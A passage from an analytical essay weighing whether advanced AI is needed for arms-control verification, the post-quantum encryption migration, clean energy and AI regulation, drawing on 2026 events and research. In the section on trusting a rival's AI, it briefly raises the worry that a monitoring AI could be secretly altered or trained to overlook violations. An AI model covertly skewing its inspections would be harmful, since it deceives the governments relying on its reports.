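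Countries have since come closer to agreeing on more modest steps. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August they had accepted 93.5 per cent of a draft report, at least informally. Part of that draft would set up another group to discuss verification. Every country has to consent to the final text, and the last session is due to open on 7 December 2026. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions. The United States, which proposed the AI system, questioned language about "legally-binding" measures, and is therefore hesitant about the commitments that the system would check.

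### What AI tools would measure

Proposals for AI in verification cover very different tools, and some need much more consent than others.

| Tool | What it would measure | Access it needs | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI analysis of satellite images | Silos, launchers, bombers and new construction | None on the ground | Nobody, unless countries have to bring weapons into view |
| A sensor at a factory gate or beside a warhead | Whether an object is of a banned type | One spot inside a secret site | The inspected government and its military |
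| AI searches of research papers and trade data | Signs of hidden biological work | Public data, or company records for a fuller search | Nobody for public data; companies and governments for the rest |
| Laboratory visits that AI helps to target | Whether the work matches its declared purpose | Buildings, staff and records | The government and the laboratory's owner |
| Monitoring devices on AI chips | How much computing a developer does, and of what kind | Data centres | Their owners and governments |

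Verification tools that need nobody's permission, such as satellites, are the easiest to adopt, and AI should be very good at analysing the images they produce. A model can compare thousands of images and detect a new silo or an unusual convoy, which might make it possible to limit some weapons without the inspectors that such limits require today. The images wouldn't reveal what a warhead contains, and a country could respond by hiding more, so the parties would still need to promise not to obstruct verification through concealment, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1972. Finding changes in photographs is a narrow task, so a specialised system can do it without the risks of a general one.

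Biology shows the limits of searching from a distance. Suppose that 5 of the world's 10,000 laboratories are secretly working on weapons, and that an AI flags 90 per cent of the guilty ones and 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It would flag about 104 laboratories, of which 4 or 5 would be guilty. Narrowing 10,000 suspects to 104 helps a great deal, but inspectors still have to visit them, and about 100 innocent laboratories have to let the inspectors in. The International Science Council's *Strengthening Compliance and Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (2025) accordingly recommends combining remote surveillance with proportionate measures on site, and allowing countries to appeal against a finding.

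Agreements on AI itself, which many people called for in 2026, would raise the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that states may refuse to limit their AI if they can't trust others to do the same. The devices that would measure a developer's computing without copying its models are mostly unproven. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, acknowledge that many of the ideal tools weren't yet feasible but argue that inspecting data centres in person can often replace them. Two governments that wanted an agreement could therefore start without waiting for better technology, if they were willing to let each other's inspectors near some of their most valuable secrets. Large data centres are also fairly easy to find, as battleships were. That advantage would fade if, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum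 expect, better algorithms make huge data centres unnecessary.

### Could AI make the trade-off worse?

AI could ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off by getting more information about compliance from the same access. It could also work as a filter, like the sensor at the Soviet missile factory, by examining secret data and reporting only whether the country had complied.

But an inspector's government would have AI too. It might use a good model to work out how a base operates from seemingly harmless material, such as photographs of a corridor, a list of staff and a few delivery records. A country deciding what to show inspectors has to assume that its rival will analyse everything this way, including with future models, so it may allow less access than it would have in 1987.

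AI could also help countries build weapons faster. In the earlier example, doubling a cheat's chance of finishing in time raised the required chance of detection from 33 to 88 per cent. If AI speeds up secret weapons work as much as it improves inspection, agreements may be no easier to reach than before.

### Trusting a rival's AI

Each side has a different reason to distrust an AI inspector. The country under inspection worries that the system will leak its secrets. The inspecting country worries that its rival has altered the system or trained it to overlook something. Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could do the monitoring and report only whether a country had complied, but both sides would have to believe that the third party was honest and that nobody had infiltrated it. The CIA's use of the inspection teams in Iraq gives governments good reason to doubt this.

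Equipment is easier to trust when it is simple. British and Norwegian researchers jointly built a detector for checking warheads, with a design that both sides could examine. It shows only a green or a red light, so neither side sees the secret measurements. Nobody can examine a large AI model as thoroughly, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers and even its makers can't tell from them what it would miss.

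Each country could instead run its own AI on shared data, so that neither has to trust the other's model. But sharing the data brings back the danger of exposing secrets. AI is easiest to accept when it leads people to evidence they can check themselves, such as a photograph of an undeclared launcher. Using AI as a filter is hardest to accept, because the inspecting country sees only the AI's answer and never the data, but it would also help most where secrecy is the obstacle.

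### When better inspection would help

The best clue to whether a better verification tool would produce a treaty is what the parties still disagree about. If they have settled the limits and are arguing over who may visit which factory, as the superpowers were in 1987, a better tool could well produce a treaty. If a government's conditions concern a war or a country outside the talks, as with New START, it won't. Governments sometimes use inspection as an excuse, so it also helps to check whether they change their position when detection improves. Most of the senators who opposed the test ban had either left office by 2012 or had the chance to reconsider in light of better detection after that, and the Senate still has not approved the treaty.

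Governments' willingness to make treaties can change quickly. In a book published in 2026, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can open the way to agreements between rivals. The Soviet Union changed its view of inspection under a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Research on inspection tools is therefore worth doing even while nobody wants a treaty, because the opportunity for one may not last long enough for researchers to invent the tools.

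If someone making the necessity argument thinks arms control fails because governments don't want limits, they can't expect AI inspection to help, since the same governments would have to sign the treaty and admit the inspectors. They can consistently hope for more from AI if they think governments want limits but can't safely check on each other. But they are then relying on a treaty, so they can no longer say that politics is hopeless.

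## Encryption upgrades and clean energy

Replacing the encryption that protects the internet and replacing coal with solar power don't require a treaty. Both remedies already work, and people invented them without advanced AI. People still have to install them, and progress has been very uneven.

### A defence that came before the threat

Most secure connections on the internet begin with public-key cryptography, which lets two computers with no previous contact agree on a secret key and check each other's identity. Older methods depend on mathematical problems that are too hard for ordinary computers but could be solved by a large enough quantum computer. Nobody has built one that large. Post-quantum cryptography runs on ordinary computers but depends on different problems, which researchers believe a quantum computer couldn't solve either.

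The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a public competition for encryption methods that resist quantum computers in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). Spies can copy encrypted traffic now and store it until they can read it, so each year of delay in upgrading exposes more traffic to later decryption.

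Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large number of websites, reported these levels of adoption in the autumn of 2025:

| Part of the internet | Share using post-quantum methods |
|---|---|
| Traffic between people and Cloudflare | Just over 50% |
| The 100,000 most popular web domains | 39% |
| Websites' own servers behind Cloudflare | 3.7% |
| Public certificates that prove a website's identity | None |

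Traffic from people moved to the new encryption fastest because a handful of companies could make the change for everyone. Google turned it on in desktop Chrome in March 2024, other browser makers followed, and most users never noticed. Websites' servers have many more owners, each of whom has to make the change. A page can therefore reach Cloudflare under the old encryption and then travel to the visitor under the new one.

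Even the easy part of the upgrade was delayed. Google began testing post-quantum methods in Chrome in 2016, but a small share of connections broke in later trials because some network equipment couldn't handle the larger messages. Cloudflare thinks Chrome would otherwise have switched about five years sooner.

Cloudflare's *The post-quantum EO is an important milestone* (2026) reported that by June 2026 more than two-thirds of browser traffic to Cloudflare had the new encryption, but the upgrade of identity checks had only just begun. That upgrade needs browsers, servers and the organisations that issue certificates to change together. Cloudflare's *Post-quantum authentication to origins is now supported* gives 2027 as the target for first deploying a new kind of web certificate.

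### What AI found in December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. In *Feds*, Matishak and Martin (2026) reported that AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting some of the cryptography in use. Three days later Anthropic (2026) published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They are keeping their methods secret.

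Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the Americans through classified channels and confirmed that it was new and valid.

The weaknesses had always been there, and the replacement had been available for more than two years. The discovery posed little threat to organisations that had finished upgrading, but publishing the standards had done nothing to protect those that hadn't started. In July the cryptographer Matthew Green, whose comment Willison (2026) reproduced, had said that this "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the study of how to break codes, because the world was already changing its algorithms. The timing was lucky, because if AI had found the same weaknesses in 2016, there would have been no standard to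 move to.

This episode gives the necessity argument only limited support. AI found the danger, but people had already devised the remedy while preparing for quantum computers. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that other countries' laboratories could make the same discoveries. That gives a careful developer good reason to look for weaknesses before its rivals do. But, as with Yudkowsky's pivotal act, protection from other people's AI can't be a reason to start building AI.

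### Whether the warning speeds up adoption

Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the discovery, had expected to spend several more years upgrading their own systems. In their statement of 5 December, they said they now aim to finish by the middle of 2027, and sooner for the most critical systems. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and six other large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster migration but set no common deadline.

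Governments have moved less. In October NIST still planned to allow the older methods until 2035 (EconoTimes, *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035*, 2026). On 3 December NIST said it would soon publish a more aggressive timetable (Soghoian, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026). Britain kept its target of upgrading the highest-priority systems by the end of 2030, though the technical chief of its cyber agency said the discovery should end any idea that the deadlines were optional.

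All of this happened within four days, too soon for anyone to measure a change in what organisations had installed. Deadlines were also moving before the warning. In April Cloudflare brought its target forward to 2029 because of advances in quantum computing. Google had chosen the same year. In June President Trump ordered federal agencies to upgrade the encryption of their most important systems by the end of 2030 and their digital signatures by the end of 2031. The warning also came after the rule requiring new equipment for national security systems to use post-quantum methods from 1 January 2027. AI probably deserves most of the credit for Anthropic's and OpenAI's new dates, and much less for the other deadlines.

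Those two companies also know exactly what they found, while a hospital or a water company has to spend money based on a warning that contains no details. Keeping the methods secret is sensible because publishing them would help attackers, but it makes the warning less persuasive to anyone with a tight budget. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, also worries that organizations will move too fast. He expects a rushed migration to cost much more than a planned one, and points out that it could knock important systems offline.

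The organisations with the least money will probably be the slowest to upgrade their encryption. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes a security executive who expects critical infrastructure and other organisations short of funds and staff to struggle most. The executive's company sells help with such upgrades, but the point is plausible. Trump's order sets no deadline for private operators of power grids, hospitals or water systems. It does press federal contractors to upgrade by the end of 2030. Many of their products will end up in hospitals and small businesses, so government purchasing could spread the new encryption well outside the public sector.

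AI could do a lot of the remaining software work, such as finding and replacing old encryption in a company's code. It would help less with equipment. NSA (2026) warned that owners may be unable to update the cryptography built into some devices, so they may have to buy new hardware. They may also have to change algorithms again. That same week, Anthropic published separate research that slightly reduced its confidence in the long-term strength of two of the new standards. The research posed no practical threat, and NIST still had confidence in the standards, but it is a good reason to build systems that let owners replace the encryption easily.

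### Solar power and private gain

Solar power has spread much further on self-interest. In *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2023*, the International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants at 46 US cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 and 4.4 cents in 2023, a fall of about 90 per cent. The price of panels has fallen by roughly 20 per cent each time the total number ever made has doubled. The world's solar capacity doubled about ten times between 2000 and 2023, and ten doublings at that rate would cut the price to about 11 per cent of its starting level (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

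In Pakistan, for example, grid electricity had become very expensive and Chinese solar panels very cheap, so households, farms and factories bought their own panels. The energy think tank Ember estimated that the country imported about 17 gigawatts of them in 2024, equal to more than a third of its grid's total generating capacity. The buyers didn't need to care about the climate or trust other countries to cut emissions.

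But politics did a lot to make the panels cheap. Germany began paying generous prices for solar electricity in 2000, when solar was still far too expensive to compete, and China later supported the factories that now make most of the world's panels. German electricity customers in effect helped pay for Pakistan's cheap panels. Public policy created a market that lowered the cost, as it did for the substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals. This required a few willing governments, but no global agreement or advanced AI.

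Solar panels bought for private gain also shifted some costs onto other people. Many Pakistanis with panels still rely on the grid at night but buy much less electricity from it, so customers who can't afford panels bear more of the fixed costs of power stations and lines.

### Permits, power lines and neighbours

A large solar farm is harder to adopt than a panel on a roof, because it needs a connection to the grid. At the end of 2023, nearly 2,600 gigawatts of proposed power plants and storage were waiting to connect in the United States, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Queued Up* (2024). That was about twice the capacity of the country's existing power plants, and most of it was solar, batteries and wind. Developers file many speculative applications, so the queue overstates what they would build. Still, a typical project completed in 2023 had taken about five years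 from its connection request to its first commercial power, compared with less than two years for one completed in 2008.

New power lines can take even longer. In 2006, developers proposed SunZia, a line to carry wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, and they began building it in 2023. People along such a route live with the pylons while customers hundreds of miles away get the electricity. Local governments also restrict renewable power plants. Columbia University's Sabin Center for Climate Change Law counted 395 such restrictions across 41 states by the end of 2023.

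Even on rooftops, panels are often a small part of the cost of solar power. Americans typically pay two to three times as much per watt as Australians for a rooftop system, partly because of tariffs, but also because of slow permits and the cost of finding customers. Panels account for well under a fifth of the American price, so an AI that made them free would save a household less than a simpler permit process might.

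Governments can also withdraw support, as the US Congress did in July 2025 when it cut short tax credits for wind and solar. A remedy that saves its owner money without a subsidy is much safer from such decisions.

### The International Energy Agency's estimate

In *Energy and AI* (April 2025), the International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated that existing AI applications, if widely adopted, could cut carbon dioxide emissions by about 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035, or around 5 per cent of emissions from energy. These applications include software that runs factories more efficiently, adjusts heating in buildings and helps vehicles save fuel. The cut would be large, but far less than it would take to stop global warming.

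The IEA saw no momentum that would ensure such wide adoption, and warned that without the right data, digital infrastructure, skills and regulation, the effect could be marginal even in 2035. Some savings could also disappear if, for example, self-driving cars drew passengers away from public transport. But the estimate left out any breakthroughs AI might make, such as a much better battery, which are what Hassabis is hoping for. The AI of 2026 is also far more capable than the AI the IEA assessed. AI could therefore probably save more than the IEA estimated, but actual savings may still fall short of the estimate if adoption is limited.

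The same report expected data centres to use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. It put the emissions from their electricity at about 180 million tonnes a year, rising to 300 million by 2035, or 500 million if AI grew especially fast. AI's applications would have to deliver about 21 per cent of the estimated savings to offset 300 million tonnes, and about 36 per cent to offset 500 million. These percentages slightly overstate the savings AI needs to deliver, since data centres also do a lot of other work. Schmidt's bet that AI will save more than it emits could therefore prove right with fairly modest adoption, but not if the IEA's warning about marginal effects came true.

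One of the IEA's examples could relieve the shortage of power lines. A line can carry more power when wind and cold keep it cool, but operators often use a fixed, cautious limit. Sensors and AI could calculate the real limit as conditions change, which the IEA thought could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing lines. Neighbours would not have to accept new pylons for this capacity. But grid companies would still have to install the system, and many American ones earn a regulated return on what they build, so they have little reason to choose cheap software over an expensive line.

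### Who benefits and who can cause delay

Private gain is the most reliable driver in both cases, but it isn't always enough. In 2024 the IEA estimated that the fossil fuel industry could have avoided about 40 per cent of its 2023 methane emissions at no net cost, because selling the captured gas would have covered the cost of the equipment. Companies didn't make many of these cuts, perhaps because they had more profitable uses for their money or weren't measuring the leaks. A landlord may likewise refuse to insulate a flat because the tenant pays for the heating.

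Adoption is even harder when the benefit goes almost entirely to other people, as with a device that captures carbon dioxide from a cement plant. Unless it also made cement cheaper, hardly anyone would install it without a tax, a subsidy or a law.

Upgrading encryption is also difficult because data is only as safe as the weakest connection it crosses. Suppose a medical record travels over ten connections, each with a 95 per cent chance of having the new encryption. If these chances are independent, the record has only a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, chance of being protected the whole way. By contrast, a country that installs 95 per cent of its planned solar panels gets about 95 per cent of the planned electricity. Slow upgraders can also put those who have already upgraded at risk. Browsers can't reject old certificates until nearly every website has a new one. Until then, an attacker who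 can forge an old certificate could impersonate even a website that has upgraded.

Solar power has no such weakest link, so it is a good example for Hassabis. His hope that cheap energy will spread without collective action is consistent with his pessimism about climate politics, and Pakistan is good evidence for that hope. His hope that energy will cost next to nothing is less well supported. According to the US Energy Information Administration, generation accounts for only a little over half of the average price of electricity in the United States. Most of the rest pays for moving it, so customers would still have to pay for the grid even if fusion power were free.

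Abundant clean energy also doesn't automatically replace dirty energy. China installed about 277 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024 and began building nearly 95 gigawatts of coal power in the same year. Some of those coal plants may run only as a backup, but global emissions still reached a record in 2025. An existing coal plant costs its owner little beyond fuel and upkeep, so the owner has little reason to close it until clean power costs less than that. Coal's price also tends to fall as countries use less of it, which makes it more attractive to the remaining users. AI could overcome this by making clean power and storage extremely cheap. If it only makes them moderately cheaper, closing the remaining coal plants in time will take the collective action that Hassabis doubts.

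## How accurate each assumption has been

Hassabis can expect cheap energy to spread and climate talks to fail without contradicting himself, but he could still be wrong about both. Clark's accuracy test applies equally to assumptions about AI and assumptions about people and states. Forecasters have left a clear record of what they expected of AI since early 2025. Researchers have studied the effects of treaties for much longer, but that record is harder to interpret.

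### Forecasts of AI

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI progress with what different groups had predicted, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts did so to a lesser degree. Company leaders were the main group that expected too much, and only slightly. Todd thinks that anyone who read the leaders' "six months" as six to 18 months would have predicted progress pretty well.

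The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published its AI's solution to one in September 2026. Schmidt had predicted this in July 2025, and Marcus had called his forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had estimated a 7 per cent chance that it would happen by the end of 2027.

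Todd gives two reasons for forecasting progress that was too slow. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd often guessed a pace halfway between the old and the new, but the new pace continued. Second, Todd misread low scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 per cent on a test is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. Someone who sees a score rise from 2 to 4 and expects 6 next will soon be making forecasts that are far too low.

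Some forecasts ran ahead of events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the pace in their own scenario of very rapid progress, a figure they later raised to about 75. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists only one success, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, among the five predictions it had settled by August. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, so a poor score is unsurprising. One of its misses is Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025. This was early but not absurd, since by June 2026 he could report that AI was writing most of the code at the major AI companies.

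This record makes it more plausible that AI will invent remedies for grave dangers, but most of the scored forecasts were about tests with checkable answers. A computer can check a mathematical proof, but finding out whether a new battery lasts takes months of charging and discharging. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers. These are early results, and after the surprises in mathematics it would be rash to assume that the weakness will last.

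### From capability to effect

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. Forecasters could therefore be wrong by decades about AI's progress in mathematics and still be right about its effect on the economy.

Slow adoption of AI can't fully explain this. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. By the end of 2025, AI was assisting with 5.7 per cent of work tasks, more than the 4 per cent most forecasters had expected. This faster adoption hadn't yet produced a comparable rise in economic output.

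Data on software development show where some of the gain goes. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters now use AI privately. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

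| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits, a measure of coding activity, rose by 180 per cent after developers adopted AI tools, while releases rose by only 30 per cent. Developers weren't assigned their tools at random, and some may have adopted AI just as they started a busy project. But the same method was also applied to coding tools without AI as a check, and adopters had followed similar trends to the developers they were matched with before adoption.

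Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the people who still have to review the code and manage releases. They estimate how easily AI's output can replace human effort at each stage, on a scale called the elasticity of substitution, where zero means not at all. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. Suppose a stage combines AI's output *X* with human effort *H*, and the two count equally. Total output is then

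*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

If *X* and *H* both start at 1, doubling *X* raises output by 21 per cent, and making *X* infinite raises it by only 26 per cent. Doubling both doubles output. So once AI has made code plentiful, more code adds almost nothing unless review also speeds up. AI may increasingly be able to do that review itself.

Reaching users is another obstacle. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had generally become more common since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of them. Either the extra apps weren't very good or people hadn't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

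Applying the same discount to medicine would be a mistake. A new app usually competes with apps people already have, while a vaccine against HIV would meet a need that has gone unmet for decades, but the vaccine would also need clinical trials and a factory. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not carry over to other fields, and they couldn't observe software that companies write for their own use. In other fields too, though, someone can be right about capability and wrong about outcomes, because capability is only one of the stages on which an outcome depends.

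Kapoor and colleagues make this argument about society as a whole. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but at a pace set by how fast people and organisations change. They criticise "technological determinism", the view that a superintelligence would remove this limit, and attribute it to many AI company heads and some of the industry's fiercest critics. They link to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example, which is a little unfair to him, since he listed human constraints among the limits on what intelligence can do.

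Kapoor and colleagues are equally critical of people who treat existing institutions as fixed. Clinical trials are a real obstacle to drugs developed with AI, but they think the useful response is to ask whether computer simulations could replace some testing or whether regulators could work differently. They have an interest in this view because they are founding a research organisation on it, but the argument is sound. It is also a problem for the necessity argument, because speeding up drug trials is a political reform, and an optimist who counts on it is assuming that politics can work.

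### What treaties have achieved

Pessimists about politics can cite *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), a review by Steven Hoffman and colleagues. According to Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, the team gathered the 224 quantitative studies of treaties among more than two countries and converted their results to a common scale to compare, for example, one treaty's effect on child labour with another's effect on trade.

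Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended results. The team found no measurable effect from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some may have done harm. For example, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, while the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade was associated with less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

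Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help was enforcement through penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, included plans to compare treaties by subject and enforcement, so the researchers didn't just search the results for a pattern afterwards. The finding gives reason to doubt that AI inspection alone will make arms control work.

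Penalties are easier to arrange in trade. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that members of the World Trade Organization exchange concessions and can bring claims against members that break their promises. Human rights treaties involve no exchange, and a government has much less to lose when another government mistreats its own citizens. Disarmament is more promising in this respect because every country has an interest in the others keeping their word. The same should be true of an agreement to limit dangerous AI.

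A lack of measurable effect can also mean a lack of good studies, as Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge. The world has more than 250,000 treaties, and 224 studies can't cover many of them. Countries also choose which treaties to join. If they join only those they would have obeyed anyway, treaties look more effective than they are. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply to a critic who had raised this selection problem, accepts that it is real but argues that a treaty can both attract countries already inclined to comply and change what they do. In the case under dispute, selection explained little of the difference between the two sides' estimates.

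Selection can also make treaties look less effective than they are, because governments may save their most ambitious treaties for problems that nobody has managed to solve. A study that compares members with non-members will also miss any benefit that reaches both, such as the cheaper substitutes for ozone-destroying chemicals that followed the Montreal Protocol.

Some treaties without strong penalties also seem to have helped. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* treats the World Health Organization's tobacco convention as a success, and credits it with helping Uruguay defend a public health measure before a tribunal. So a treaty can help a government that already wants to act, even if it can't compel one that doesn't. The 2025 pandemic agreement will test how much such treaties can do. According to *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, most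 existing tools for monitoring countries' preparedness are voluntary or rely on self-reporting, which governments can manipulate. The article still expresses hope that even "soft" international law can secure compliance, though Hoffman's results suggest lower expectations.

So it is reasonable to expect little from a new global treaty that has no penalties. But the necessity argument also has to rule out domestic laws and public spending, which the review didn't measure. The campaign against smallpox and Germany's payments for solar power both succeeded, but neither was a treaty, so the review would miss them. The review also found hints that treaties work better when fewer countries negotiate them, perhaps because a large group has to weaken the text until everyone accepts it. An agreement among the few countries that lead in AI would at least avoid that problem.

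### Calls to slow AI in 2026

In April, Grace (2026) asked in *An easy coordination problem?* what exactly prevents a pause in AI development. Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI is a huge risk, and all are rich, powerful and clever. One of them has won a world team championship in Diplomacy, a board game about negotiating. Grace asked whether, if they all decided they wanted to pause, they would really be unable to persuade the other necessary people or work out how to verify a pause. One of those people is China's leader, and Grace saw no evidence that reason or incentives could not influence him.

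Grace is right that people often say "coordination is hard" instead of explaining who refused what. But the post doesn't show that coordination is easy. At least one of the four, Amodei, doesn't want a pause. He called stopping or pausing "undesirable" as well as infeasible. The problem is therefore partly a disagreement about what to do, which better coordination wouldn't resolve.

In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. This is a request for the ability to slow down, so someone who opposed slowing down now could still sign.

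Amodei went further in November, outlining legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, place independent evaluators inside companies, and limit how fast AI can improve itself. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that he wants a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next one, and suggests that the government should be able to block training or releases. It also reports that OpenAI's leaders think companies should prove their safety measures before building smarter systems. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day.

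David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would use regulation for their own benefit. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reported that he had made a similar accusation in September. The objection is reasonable for audits and paperwork, which a giant company can afford more easily than a new competitor. It is less convincing for the waiting period, because a delay that applies only to the most advanced models mainly burdens the companies that build them and gives everyone behind them time to catch up.

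Other reactions were mixed. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) described a chilly reception outside Anthropic. By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help the industry grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). After the midterm elections, in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) saw an appetite for heavy regulation among members of the new Congress, but noted that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that his government would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on keeping humans in control of AI.

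Hardly any of this is binding. The July statement is a request, the compact is a plan to negotiate, and Amodei's legislation is an outline. Anthropic has gone further by starting to work with evaluators inside the company, but that commitment is voluntary. The United States and China have cooperated, despite their rivalry, by taking steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but a country could report every incident without slowing its AI development. Amodei's plan would let the government block training, which is the kind of enforcement that Hoffman and colleagues found helpful, but Congress would have to pass it first.

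The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that industry opinion can change within months, but they are not yet evidence that companies or governments would keep an agreement that required them to give something up.

### Whether pessimism helps to cause failure

Carlsmith points out that expecting a race can help cause one. This is true even when both sides would rather slow down. Suppose that a company gains 1 by slowing down if its rival slows too, loses 3 if it slows alone, and gains nothing by racing. If it thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, its expected gain from slowing down is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 75 per cent. If two companies each put that probability at 60 per cent, both will race. Each will then think its doubts were right, although both would have slowed down if they had known what the other wanted.

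Public statements can help with this even when they aren't binding. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed the public letter *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Each company could learn what the others think from a private survey, but a public letter also lets each know that the others know. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

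The treaty review offers some evidence that expectations matter between governments too. Poirier and Hoffman report larger effects when researchers measured from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. They suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal obligation does. The evidence is weak because a government may also sign a treaty when it has already decided to change its policy.

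More optimism wouldn't have saved every agreement. New START lapsed after Russia had tied inspections to the war in Ukraine, and the Americans wanted China included. In climate policy, as with Freiman's levee, expecting others to contribute doesn't give anyone a reason to contribute. Pessimism does the most harm when cooperation depends on trust and the pessimists are the people who need to cooperate.

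That is why Clark's warning to the powerful applies to both sides of the argument over regulation. It applies to an administration that dismisses a bill as hopeless when its own veto may be the main obstacle, and to company heads who predict that nobody will slow down.

People with a stake in a forecast can still be accurate. Company leaders had more to gain from AI hype than almost anyone else Todd scored, yet superforecasters with much less at stake did worse. Leaders know what their labs are working on, and their confidence helps raise the money that pays for progress. These are reasons to take Amodei seriously when he predicts what Anthropic will do. His predictions about what the Chinese government will never accept deserve less weight, because he has no inside knowledge of that government and no control over it.
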